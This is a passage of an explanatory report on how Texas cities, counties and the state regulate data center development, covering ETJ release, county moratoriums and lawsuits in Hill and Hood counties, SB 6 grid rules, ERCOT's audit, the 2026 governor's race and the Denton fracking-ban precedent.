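| City property tax | Yes | No | No |
| Terms of city water and sewer service | City, for its customers | City, for its customers | City, for its customers |

State law forbids a city to use its platting rules in its extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ) to control how a property is used or the height, size or number of its buildings. If a data center's plat meets the ordinary standards, the city has to approve it. Some projects may not need a subdivision plat, because dividing land into parts larger than five acres usually doesn't count as a subdivision if each part has road access and the owner dedicates no new public works.

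A home-rule city may also prohibit nuisances within 5,000 feet of its limits. That power could help it act against a very loud data center, but a court would be unlikely to let it declare every data center a nuisance in advance.

Fort Worth can set terms for city water at the two data centers proposed in its extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ), but its requirement for proof of grid approval may not survive a legal challenge there. A developer could argue that a special platting rule for data centers is an illegal attempt to regulate land use.

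### Leaving the ETJ

Since September 2023, a state law, SB 2038, has let landowners remove their property from a city's extraterritorial jurisdiction (ETJ). The owners of a majority of the land by value can petition for release, so a developer that owns its whole site can petition alone. More than half of an area's registered voters can also petition, or residents can seek an election. A city that receives a valid petition must release the land. If it doesn't act, the land is released automatically, usually after about 45 days.

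The city then loses its power over plats on that land and cannot take the land back into its ETJ or annex it unless the owner asks. County rules still apply.

The law makes an exception for land within five miles of a military base with an active training program, which generally has to stay in the ETJ. This could matter on the west side of Fort Worth, near the naval air station. Another exception covers land whose owners voluntarily joined an ETJ in a county, such as Hays, that has more than 240,000 people and grew by over 50 percent between 2010 and 2020.

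A data center developer gains less from leaving a city's ETJ than a home builder would, because a campus on one large tract has few lots and streets for the city to review. But the option to leave weakens any city that tries to make its ETJ rules much stricter than the county's.

### Trading annexation for water

Annexation would bring a site under the city's zoning and taxes, but since 2019 Texas cities have generally needed the consent of landowners or local voters to annex land. A city can still bargain for that consent. If a developer needs water or sewer service and the nearest lines belong to the city, the city may offer to extend them once the owner asks for annexation. This bargaining works best outside the city's state-certified service area, where the city generally has no duty to provide service.

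San Marcos's data center ban would apply to any land the city annexes, so a data center developer outside the city limits has little reason to ask for annexation. The exception is an owner who files the first permit application for a planned use before annexation begins, because the city generally has to allow that use afterward.

Instead, the city could sign a development agreement. State law allows a city and a landowner in the ETJ to agree that the land will stay outside the city for up to 45 years while the owner follows some city rules. San Marcos could offer treated wastewater to Cloudburst, the data center planned at its edge, in exchange for limits on noise and groundwater use. The council might then find it hard to explain to residents why it was helping a data center open just after banning them.

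Granbury, the Hood County seat, annexed a data center site, which gave the city more control over the site but also made city leaders answerable for what happens there. The project became public in July 2025 as "Project Patriot", and as of June 2026 the city said it had received no development plans. In July residents began recall efforts against five city leaders over how Granbury had handled the project, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

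### Why counties can do so little

Like a general-law city, a Texas county has only the powers that state law grants it or necessarily implies, and most counties have no statute that lets them zone.

In *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), the Texas attorney general's office applied this rule to a proposed moratorium. Franklin County, in northeast Texas, had proposed stopping the construction and permitting of large solar farms. Supporters relied on the county's powers over roads and public health. The office found that the road laws cover matters such as traffic, load limits and overweight trucks, so they could not justify stopping a solar farm. It read the health law as letting a county enforce existing laws but not make new ones. It concluded that a court would probably find a moratorium based on those laws invalid.

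That reasoning would apply equally to a data center. But the opinion covers only the statutes that Franklin County and its supporters cited, so it leaves open whether another law might support a moratorium.

A county can still review subdivisions, regulate the use of its roads and enforce floodplain rules. It can also offer tax breaks in return for promises. Project Patriot in Hood County shows how weak that bargaining position can be. In July 2025 County Judge Ron Massingill, who led the commissioners court, asked it to signal support for waiving the project's property taxes. He argued that a tax deal might be the only leverage the county would ever have, and suggested asking for "beautification of the building site".

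The commissioners approved the nonbinding measure 3–1 without being told that the project was a data center. An economic development official from Granbury said a confidentiality agreement prevented her from answering their questions. The commissioners could hardly judge what concessions to demand without knowing how much water or power the project would use. Public Citizen (2026) later asked lawmakers to give counties more authority so they would not need to use incentives as leverage.

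### Hill County's moratorium

On May 12, 2026, Hill County voted 3–2 to pause new data centers in its unincorporated areas for up to one year. Land-use specialist Robert Paterson told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Texas had no "good test case" on whether counties may do this. He thought Hill County was on good legal ground because its pause had an end date and its leaders wanted to study risks to health and safety. Those facts would help show that the pause was reasonable, but they don't establish that a statute authorized it.

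RCM Hill LLC sued in federal court on May 27, seeking $100 million. The company, which had contracted to buy land for a data center in Hill County, said the county's moratorium threatened its ability to meet state requirements for requesting a grid connection, according to Goldenstein. Its complaint also quoted county officials who had called the moratorium illegal before it passed (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*).

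*Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, lists RCM Hill's main claims: that the county had no authority to impose a moratorium, and that the pause took the company's property without compensation, violated due process and interfered with contracts.

The argument about authority was the strongest. The claim that the pause had taken all the property's value was weaker, because in Tahoe-Sierra (2002) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. RCM Hill could still try to prove a taking from its particular losses, but it would have had trouble justifying $100 million for a 23-day pause.

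On June 4 the commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium and adopted a checklist that requires developers to disclose a project's effects on infrastructure, traffic and resources. County Judge Shane Brassell considered the moratorium a success. He said some of the "less desirable" projects had left and the county had gained time to learn about others.

Brassell said various state statutes authorize the checklist, but K&L Gates reported that questions about its legality remained. A developer has less reason to sue if the county only collects information, but to block a project because of the answers, the county will again need a statute that allows it.

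Because the county backed down, no court ruled on the moratorium. The threat of damages still led other counties to drop similar plans, according to MultiState, a lobbying firm. But Austin County, a rural county west of Houston that does not include the city of Austin, adopted a pause.

### Hood County's special law

Hood County has a better legal argument than most counties. A 1999 state law, now subchapter K of Local Government Code chapter 231, lets it regulate development in unincorporated areas to protect the watershed of Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. The county uses this power to review concept plans for large projects.

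Commissioner Dave Eagle argued that the law also allowed a moratorium. A draft order, Hood County Commissioners Court's *Approving Amendments to the Hood County Development Permit Regulations* (2026), would have stopped applications and site permits for industrial development. Texas Scorecard reported that the county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm advised that the county could not impose a moratorium. State Senator Paul Bettencourt and Representative Jared Patterson also warned against it. State Representative Shelby Slawson, whose district includes Hood County, disagreed with them.

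The commissioners rejected a six-month moratorium 3–2 on February 10, 2026, and again by the same vote two weeks later. On February 23, County Attorney Matt Mills asked Attorney General Ken Paxton whether subchapter K allows a moratorium and, if so, for how long.

Hood County was still waiting for an answer on August 11, according to *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026). State law normally gives the attorney general 180 days to respond, which would have run out in late August, but his office can extend the deadline by notifying the requester. Love also reported that data center executives and political action committees had given at least $448,000 to Paxton's U.S. Senate campaign. The donations create an apparent conflict of interest, but they do not show that he delayed the opinion or indicate what it would say.

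An answer for Hood County may not help other counties, as E&E News' *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* noted, because most have no law like subchapter K. According to the Texas Association of Counties, Delta County, in northeast Texas, asked more broadly whether counties have any authority to impose moratoriums on energy projects and data centers. An answer to that question would matter more to Hays and Hill counties.

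### Stricter rules in Hood County, and two lawsuits

After the moratorium failed, Hood County tightened its ordinary rules. In March the commissioners unanimously required more information about water, energy and drainage. They also limited buildings, parking lots and other structures to 10 percent of a site, down from 50 percent. On an 862-acre campus, that cut the area a developer could cover from 431 acres to about 86.

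Matt Long, who helped write the rules as a member of the county's development commission, said the aim was to make them strict enough that no more data centers would come. A developer could quote him in court as evidence that the county was imposing a ban it had no power to adopt.

The commissioners also revoked their approval of a concept plan for Fort Spunky, a data center campus proposed by Pacifico Energy. The Acton Municipal Utility District had refused to supply the campus with water, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan*. Pacifico sued about three weeks after the vote, arguing that the county could not use concerns about water to reject the project. The lawsuit was pending in early June.

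A second lawsuit concerned Project Red and Project Yellow, two data centers planned on 677 acres beside existing power plants. The commissioners twice delayed voting on the projects. The developers, National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital, argued that the county had missed a 30-day legal deadline and that their concept plans were therefore automatically approved.

District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed that lawsuit on July 14. The county had argued that the deadline applies only to the types of "development plans" listed in the statute, and that the list doesn't include these projects' concept plans. But the list does include a "general plan" and a "land development application", so the developers can plausibly argue that it covers an early plan for a whole site.

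They appealed to the Second Court of Appeals in Fort Worth, and there was no sign of a decision by early December. The ruling means that the two projects did not win approval by default. It does not let the county reject them for any reason it likes, and Texas Policy Research pointed out that it did not broadly expand county power.

In June, Hood County commissioners voted 3–1 to approve Comanche Circle, a data center campus of more than 2,000 acres, without conditions (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*). Its developer, Ryan Hughes, had argued in April that the county had no authority even to require a concept plan.

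Opponents have therefore also focused on water and power. Fort Worth Weekly's *Data Center Tussle in Paluxy* (2026) reported that the energy company NRG had withdrawn its air permit application for a power plant that would have supplied one large project. A utility's refusal can do more to stop a project than a county vote if the developer has no other source of water or power.

Hood County could also reverse its February vote against a moratorium. Massingill, who voted against it, did not seek reelection. Mark Lowery, who ran unopposed to replace him, called himself "a solid no" on data centers. If the other four votes are the same as in February, Lowery could turn the 3–2 defeat into a 3–2 majority for a pause in 2027. The county would then risk the kind of lawsuit that made Hill County retreat.

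### Hays County

Hays County has no special watershed law like Hood County's and no moratorium for a developer to challenge. Its resolution is nonbinding, so the projects around San Marcos can proceed if they get the permits, water and power they need.

Cloudburst may depend less on the grid than many data centers do. In February 2025 the pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to supply Cloudburst's campus with enough natural gas to generate up to about 1.2 gigawatts, more than three times Highlander's planned demand. If Cloudburst builds its own power plant, it will need a state air permit, which neither San Marcos nor Hays County can grant or deny.

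## What is the state doing about data centers, and could it overrule the cities?

Texas courted data centers for more than a decade, then spent much of 2026 trying to slow them down. The Legislature could still void the San Marcos ban with a short statute. That became less likely on November 3, when Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative who had campaigned for a statewide moratorium, defeated Governor Greg Abbott. She had expected to face Republican majorities, but she and her Democratic allies will control the state government, according to Guo (2026), in *With Democrats in control, how will Gina Hinojosa govern?*

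### Tax breaks and quick connections

In 2013 the Legislature exempted qualifying data centers from the state's 6.25 percent sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, electricity and other purchases. The basic exemption requires an investment of at least $200 million within five years and at least 20 new permanent jobs. Highlander, the project San Marcos rejected, would barely have met the jobs requirement. The Texas Tribune reported in August that the state comptroller projects the exemption will cost $3.2 billion over two years.

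The state loses that sales tax, while cities, counties and school districts collect property tax from the same buildings. *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) describes a study projecting that data centers will generate $5.1 billion a year in local tax revenue by 2028 but keep billions more in tax breaks. A data center can therefore be a good deal for a city even if it hurts the state budget.

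Texas also offered fast access to electricity. Most of the state has its own grid, largely outside federal regulation, so a developer deals mainly with ERCOT and the PUC. But ERCOT had designed its process to handle 40 to 50 large projects, and 225 new requests arrived in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT studied each project separately, and new requests nearby could make a study out of date almost as soon as it was finished.

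### Why a city can refuse a building but not a connection

Zoning covers land and buildings. Customers arrange grid connections with the utility that owns the power lines, under rules set by the PUC and ERCOT. San Marcos can keep a data center off a site inside the city, but it cannot order another utility to refuse power to one outside the city limits. An approved connection also does not give a developer the right to build something the city's zoning prohibits.

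ERCOT's rules give local decisions some weight. Developers of certain advanced projects have to attest that they hold the discretionary approvals their site needs, or that it needs none, according to an August presentation by ERCOT (2026). A rezoning is usually a discretionary approval, so if a council refuses one, the developer could lose its place in the state's study as well as its site.

Fort Worth's ordinance works the opposite way, requiring developers to show proof of grid approval before they apply for a plat or building permit. A developer could get stuck between the two requirements, but could probably satisfy both by getting the land zoned first, then the state's approval, then the city permits. A city generally has to issue those permits if the plans meet its code.

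### What SB 6 requires

SB 6, which took effect in June 2025, is the state's main law on connecting very large electricity users. It covers customers that ask for at least 75 megawatts at one site, and the PUC may lower that threshold.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires the customer to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study of how its demand would affect the transmission system. The customer pays again if it later asks for more power. The utility credits any unused money toward the customer's later costs at the same site.

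A fee of $100,000 is 0.01 percent of the cost of a billion-dollar data center, so it will deter few serious developers. The disclosure rules may have more effect. A customer must disclose whether it controls the site and whether it is considering a similar project elsewhere in Texas that might replace this one, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The customer must also report any on-site backup generation that could supply at least half its demand.

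These rules respond to a practice that makes it hard to plan the grid. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports complaints from grid operators and utilities that developers ask to connect at several sites and wait to see which is approved first. A 2023 law made the problem worse by requiring ERCOT to include prospective large users in its forecasts without fully vetting them.

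SB 6 also required the PUC to set a standard for financial commitments. Projects in ERCOT's current study generally have to post $50,000 per megawatt, which would have been $19 million for Highlander's 380 megawatts. That gives developers a much stronger reason than the study fee does to request only the power they expect to use.

Under the law, ERCOT can have utilities order data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators or use less power in an emergency, before it resorts to blackouts. ERCOT must give notice and first use nearly all its other reserves, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas energy research group. An order does not excuse a data center from emissions limits or other environmental rules.

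If the shortage gets worse, utilities may have to cut customers off to keep the whole grid from collapsing. SB 6 makes large customers that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025 subject to these cuts, unless they are critical facilities such as hospitals. This helps protect households from blackouts. But a data center may run many generators at once during such an emergency, and its neighbors could hear and smell them.

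If a data center shares the site and grid connection of an existing power plant, the law also requires the state to make sure the plant can still serve everyone else in an emergency. This requirement applies only to plants that existed before September 1, 2025, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to a state Senate committee. A developer can avoid it by building a new plant for its data center.

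### The PUC's rules

SB 6 leaves many of the details to the PUC. On February 6, 2026, the commission approved a rule on forecasting demand from large users, according to ERCOT. According to the Compute Law Blog, on March 12 the commission published its main proposed rule on connecting these users to the grid, and it must finish new rules on sharing transmission costs by December 31, 2026.

The cost rules affect household bills. Under the existing method, a large customer's share of the costs depends on its demand during the grid's busiest 15 minutes in each of the four summer months. A data center that switches to its own generators at those times can therefore pay less for lines it uses all year, leaving other customers to pay more.

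SB 6 does not regulate a data center's noise, water use or distance from homes, so it would not replace the protections a city would lose by giving up its zoning rules.

### Requests for five times the record demand

ERCOT's figures show why the state became concerned about electricity. By June 2026, large users had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts (474,000 megawatts) to the grid, about 90 percent of it for data centers. Demand on the grid hit a record 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, according to ERCOT and a federal analysis, EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026).

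| Demand | Gigawatts | Compared with the record peak |
|---|---|---|
| Record peak, July 22, 2026 | 91.1 | 1 |
| All requests from large users, June 2026 | 474 | 5.2 times |
| Requests eligible for ERCOT's first batch study, July 2026 | About 205 | 2.2 times |
| Data centers and crypto mines awaiting only final approval to switch on by the end of 2026 | 6.6 | 7 percent |

Developers will not build anything close to 474 gigawatts. Vegas's breakdown in late July put the total slightly higher, at 498 gigawatts, but 274 of those belonged to 315 projects with no qualifying study. The 6.6 gigawatts is also a maximum, the peak those 17 projects expect to reach over five years. Still, they alone could add demand equal to 7 percent of the record.

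The number of projects is less clear than their total size. The requests in Vegas's breakdown add up to 688, while news reports put the queue at 1,800 to 2,000. Those reports may have included power plants and batteries, which are in a separate queue that had 1,949 requests in June.

To deal with the backlog, ERCOT created Batch Zero, a study of many large projects together. From it, each developer will learn how much power the grid can supply to its project in each year from 2028 to 2032, and which new transmission lines the projects need. ERCOT was due to deliver the results by April 9, 2027, though it warned in August that the date might change.

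Many applications had basic problems. Each developer must submit a technical model of how its equipment will behave on the grid. By August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18 percent acceptable on first review.

### Abbott's change of position

In November 2025, Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" when he announced a $40 billion investment by Google. On June 10, 2026, he called for tighter rules in a letter to the PUC and ERCOT, asking that data centers supply new generating capacity, cover the cost of their infrastructure and reuse water. He also wanted setbacks and other measures to protect neighbors, and he asked lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemption, KTBB (2026) reported.

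The letter came six days before the San Marcos ban. On June 30, at a campaign stop in the East Texas town of Bullard, Abbott went further and said the state must prohibit AI data centers in "rural Texas neighborhoods", according to *Abbott calls for ban on data center development in rural Texas* (Goldenstein and Guo, 2026). His campaign spokesman said this was consistent with the June letter, although the letter had proposed ways to limit data centers' effects, not to prohibit them.

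Abbott did not define "rural neighborhood," so a ban could cover only land near groups of country homes or all unincorporated land. Either version could help residents where counties cannot zone, but the broader one might also push developers toward cities, making city zoning more important.

Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, objected that Abbott's directives lacked legal force. He was right that a governor cannot create a zoning rule or repeal a tax exemption by letter. But the governor appoints the PUC's members, and regulators can act on his requests when existing law gives them the power. Abbott publicly defended the directives as working. He said he had established "clear guardrails", and his office pointed to developers who had promised to comply.

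Miller also thought that rural anger over data centers and power lines could help a Democrat win a statewide race, The Texas Tribune reported. Abbott was by then criticizing the industry, but Hinojosa could still remind voters that he had invited it to Texas and accepted donations from its executives.

### The August audit

On August 3, Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit data centers seeking to connect to the grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study the same day. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more the final approval they need to draw power.

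Under the order, developers could keep building data centers, and ERCOT could keep processing their applications. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explained that the order was "not a moratorium on data center development". Projects of 25 to 75 megawatts could still connect. In April, 157 data centers and crypto mines of that size were in line, with a combined demand of about 8.8 gigawatts.

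ERCOT divided the work into two reviews. In one, it checks whether projects in Batch Zero are real and ready. That review covers about 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined demand of about 200 gigawatts, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). Developers must document that they control their land, have ordered equipment and have posted financial security, and ERCOT planned to inspect some sites. It will disqualify projects that fail or don't respond.

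ERCOT had already planned a similar check for later in the study, so for many developers Abbott's order mainly made it happen sooner, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

The newer community impact review covers topics including water use and what developers are doing to protect neighbors. It also includes projects of 25 to 75 megawatts, which helps explain why ERCOT expected to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

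The state badly needs the information, since only 28 companies replied when the PUC and the state's water planning agency surveyed data center operators about water and electricity in the spring. But ERCOT's August plan set no noise or water limits for projects, so a developer could disclose a serious effect on its neighbors and still pass the readiness check.

Abbott later extended the pause to environmental permits, The Texas Tribune reported, but that part of the pause has ended. State regulators were reviewing data center permits again by November 18, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026).

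As of early December, ERCOT does not appear to have published the results of either review. It planned to file both reports on December 10, and the PUC was due to meet on December 17. Large data centers could start receiving final approval soon afterward unless the PUC or the new governor extends the pause.

### What Texans told pollsters

The polls show broad opposition, but their questions measured different things:

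| Poll | People surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Texas and Texas Politics Project, June 2026 | Texans | Building data centers in their community | 56% opposed, including 42% strongly |
| Same poll | Rural Texans | Same | 62% opposed, half strongly |
| University of Houston, October 2026 | Likely Texas voters | Limits on how many data centers developers can build in the state | 79% in favor |
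| NBC and SSRS exit poll, November 2026 | Voters nationwide | A new data center in their community | 76% opposed |

The Texas Politics Project usually surveys about 1,200 registered voters, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. The June majority is therefore unlikely to be the result of sampling error, though the rural result is less precise because it comes from fewer people.

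A person can oppose a data center nearby and still want Texas to have them. The Houston result, reported in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026), is stronger evidence of support for statewide restrictions because it concerned the whole state. But the question was about limits, which need not mean a ban like San Marcos's. None of these questions was about whether the state should be able to overrule a city.

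### What the election changed

Hinojosa promised an "immediate moratorium" on data centers until the Legislature passes "real protections" for Texans, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). She also wants laws requiring companies to hire skilled union labor and barring them from using nondisclosure agreements. Hood County's commissioners encountered such an agreement when they voted on Project Patriot.

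Hinojosa will face the same legal limits as Abbott when she takes office in January 2027. She can ask the PUC and ERCOT to delay grid connections, and environmental regulators to delay permits. She probably cannot order every city to stop issuing building permits without a new law or unusual emergency powers. A developer with its own power plant and all its permits might be able to proceed.

Martin and Baddour (2026) noted in *Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* that the new state leaders can also appoint environmental regulators. Replacing the current ones takes time, because the governor's appointees to the PUC and the state environmental agency serve staggered six-year terms and need Senate approval. Hinojosa will probably have to work with some of Abbott's appointees at first.

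Her veto may matter more to San Marcos than her moratorium. Overriding it would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a bill to cancel local data center bans would need either her consent or very broad support, including from many Democrats.

Anger about data centers contributed to the Democratic victory, but it is hard to say how much. Voters also cared about the economy and other issues, and Abbott too had promised to restrict the industry. The result suggests that supporting data centers had become politically risky, but it is weaker evidence that voters endorsed any particular law.

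### What the Legislature may do in 2027

The session runs from January 12 to May 31. Lawmakers generally cannot pass bills in the first 60 days unless the governor declares the subject an emergency, which Hinojosa could do for data centers. Most new laws take effect at the end of August or on September 1, but a two-thirds vote in each chamber can make one effective immediately. On the usual schedule, a new law would take effect after Fort Worth's moratorium had expired, even if the council extended it.

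Committees began studying data centers before the election. Vegas presented his figures to the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce on July 29. In August, residents and local officials raised concerns about water, noise and electricity before the State Affairs Committee (Medeiros, 2026, *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*).

Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the first day they could (FOX 4, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*, 2026). Two of the first proposals on data centers came from Republican senators. Joan Huffman filed a bill to repeal the industry's tax exemptions (KRIS 6 News, *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions*, 2026). Charles Perry proposed protecting water supplies and communities from the effects of data centers (The Gilmer Mirror, *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation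 to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities*, 2026).

Repealing the exemption looks like the easiest change to pass. Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton both supported repeal, although Paxton voted for the exemption as a state senator in 2013. Repeal would remove a reason to build in Texas, but it wouldn't give any city or county more control over where companies build.

Local authority over data centers is more divisive. Senator Paul Bettencourt wants the state to make San Marcos reverse its ban, and the Data Center Coalition opposes such bans. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for U.S. Senate, proposed letting local officials approve or reject data centers.

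Texas Policy Research, which wants predictable statewide rules, argues that neighbors don't need new government powers because they already have remedies, such as nuisance lawsuits. It also opposes subsidies for the industry.

A nuisance lawsuit is a poor substitute for zoning. A resident usually has to wait for the noise to start, pay for lawyers and experts, and prove that the harm is substantial. By then the company may have spent a billion dollars on the building, and a judge may be reluctant to close it. The group's concern about predictability is more persuasive, but statewide minimum standards could address part of it without canceling local rules.

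The effect of state standards on the San Marcos ban would depend largely on whether cities could set stricter rules. San Marcos could keep its ban if the Legislature required, for example, a 500-foot setback and let cities demand more. But a law allowing any data center that met the state standard to be built in an industrial district would override the ban. The industry might accept fairly strict rules in exchange for certainty about where it could build.

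Even lawmakers who want to protect communities could weaken city rules by accident. If they put new siting standards in one of the legal codes covered by HB 2127, the 2023 preemption law, a developer could argue that the state now occupies the field. They could prevent this by expressly letting cities adopt stricter rules, including bans, in the same bill.

### Denton's fracking ban

Texas has overridden a local ban before. In November 2014, about 59 percent of voters in Denton approved a ban on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in the city. Fracking forces fluid into underground rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Residents had complained about noise, fumes and wells close to homes. The Texas Oil and Gas Association and the state's General Land Office sued almost immediately.

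The Legislature acted before those cases came to trial. Governor-elect Abbott had warned in January 2015 that local bans were creating a "patchwork quilt" of rules. Lawmakers from both parties then passed HB 40 by 122–18 in the House and 24–7 in the Senate. Abbott signed it on May 18, about six and a half months after Denton's vote, and it took effect immediately. Denton's council repealed the ban in June.

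HB 40 gives the state control over oil and gas operations but leaves cities some power above ground, where they can regulate traffic, noise, lights, emergency response and reasonable setbacks. City rules must be "commercially reasonable" and must not effectively prohibit drilling by a reasonably careful operator.

Denton's experience shows how quickly the Legislature can end a local ban, even if local voters support it. But the case for overriding San Marcos is weaker. A company can build a data center elsewhere, while the owner of gas beneath Denton could not move it. The Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, also already issued drilling permits and supervised wells, whereas no state agency decides whether a piece of land is suitable for a data center.

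The state also had a clearer financial interest in 2015. Texas taxes oil and gas production, and it owned some of the minerals under Denton. Data centers bring the state other benefits, but their sales tax exemption costs it about $1.6 billion a year.

The politics have changed most. In 2015 the governor and large majorities in both chambers wanted to protect drilling. In 2026 both major candidates for governor promised to restrict data centers, and the one who promised more restrictions won. *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (Walden, 2026) reports that Democrats now face questions about how to keep those promises. A direct copy of HB 40 therefore looks unlikely in 2027, though a later Legislature could pass one.

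Such a law would void the San Marcos ban and probably prevent Fort Worth from imposing another moratorium. Fort Worth's proposed 350-foot setback and noise limits would have a good chance of surviving, since a large campus could still meet them. San Antonio's requirement for a council vote on every project would be harder to defend, especially if the council started rejecting projects that met all its written standards.
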